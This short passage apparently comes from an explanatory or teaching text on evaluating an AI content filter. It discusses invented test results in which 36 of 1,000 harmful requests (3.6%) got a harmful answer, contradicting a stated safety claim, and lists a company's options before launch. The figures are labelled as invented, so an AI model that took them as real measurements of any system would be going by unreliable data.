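In the filter test's invented results, 36 of 1,000 harmful requests (3.6%) got a harmful answer, which would contradict the second claim. The company would have to improve the filters, accept a higher limit and explain why, or delay the launch.
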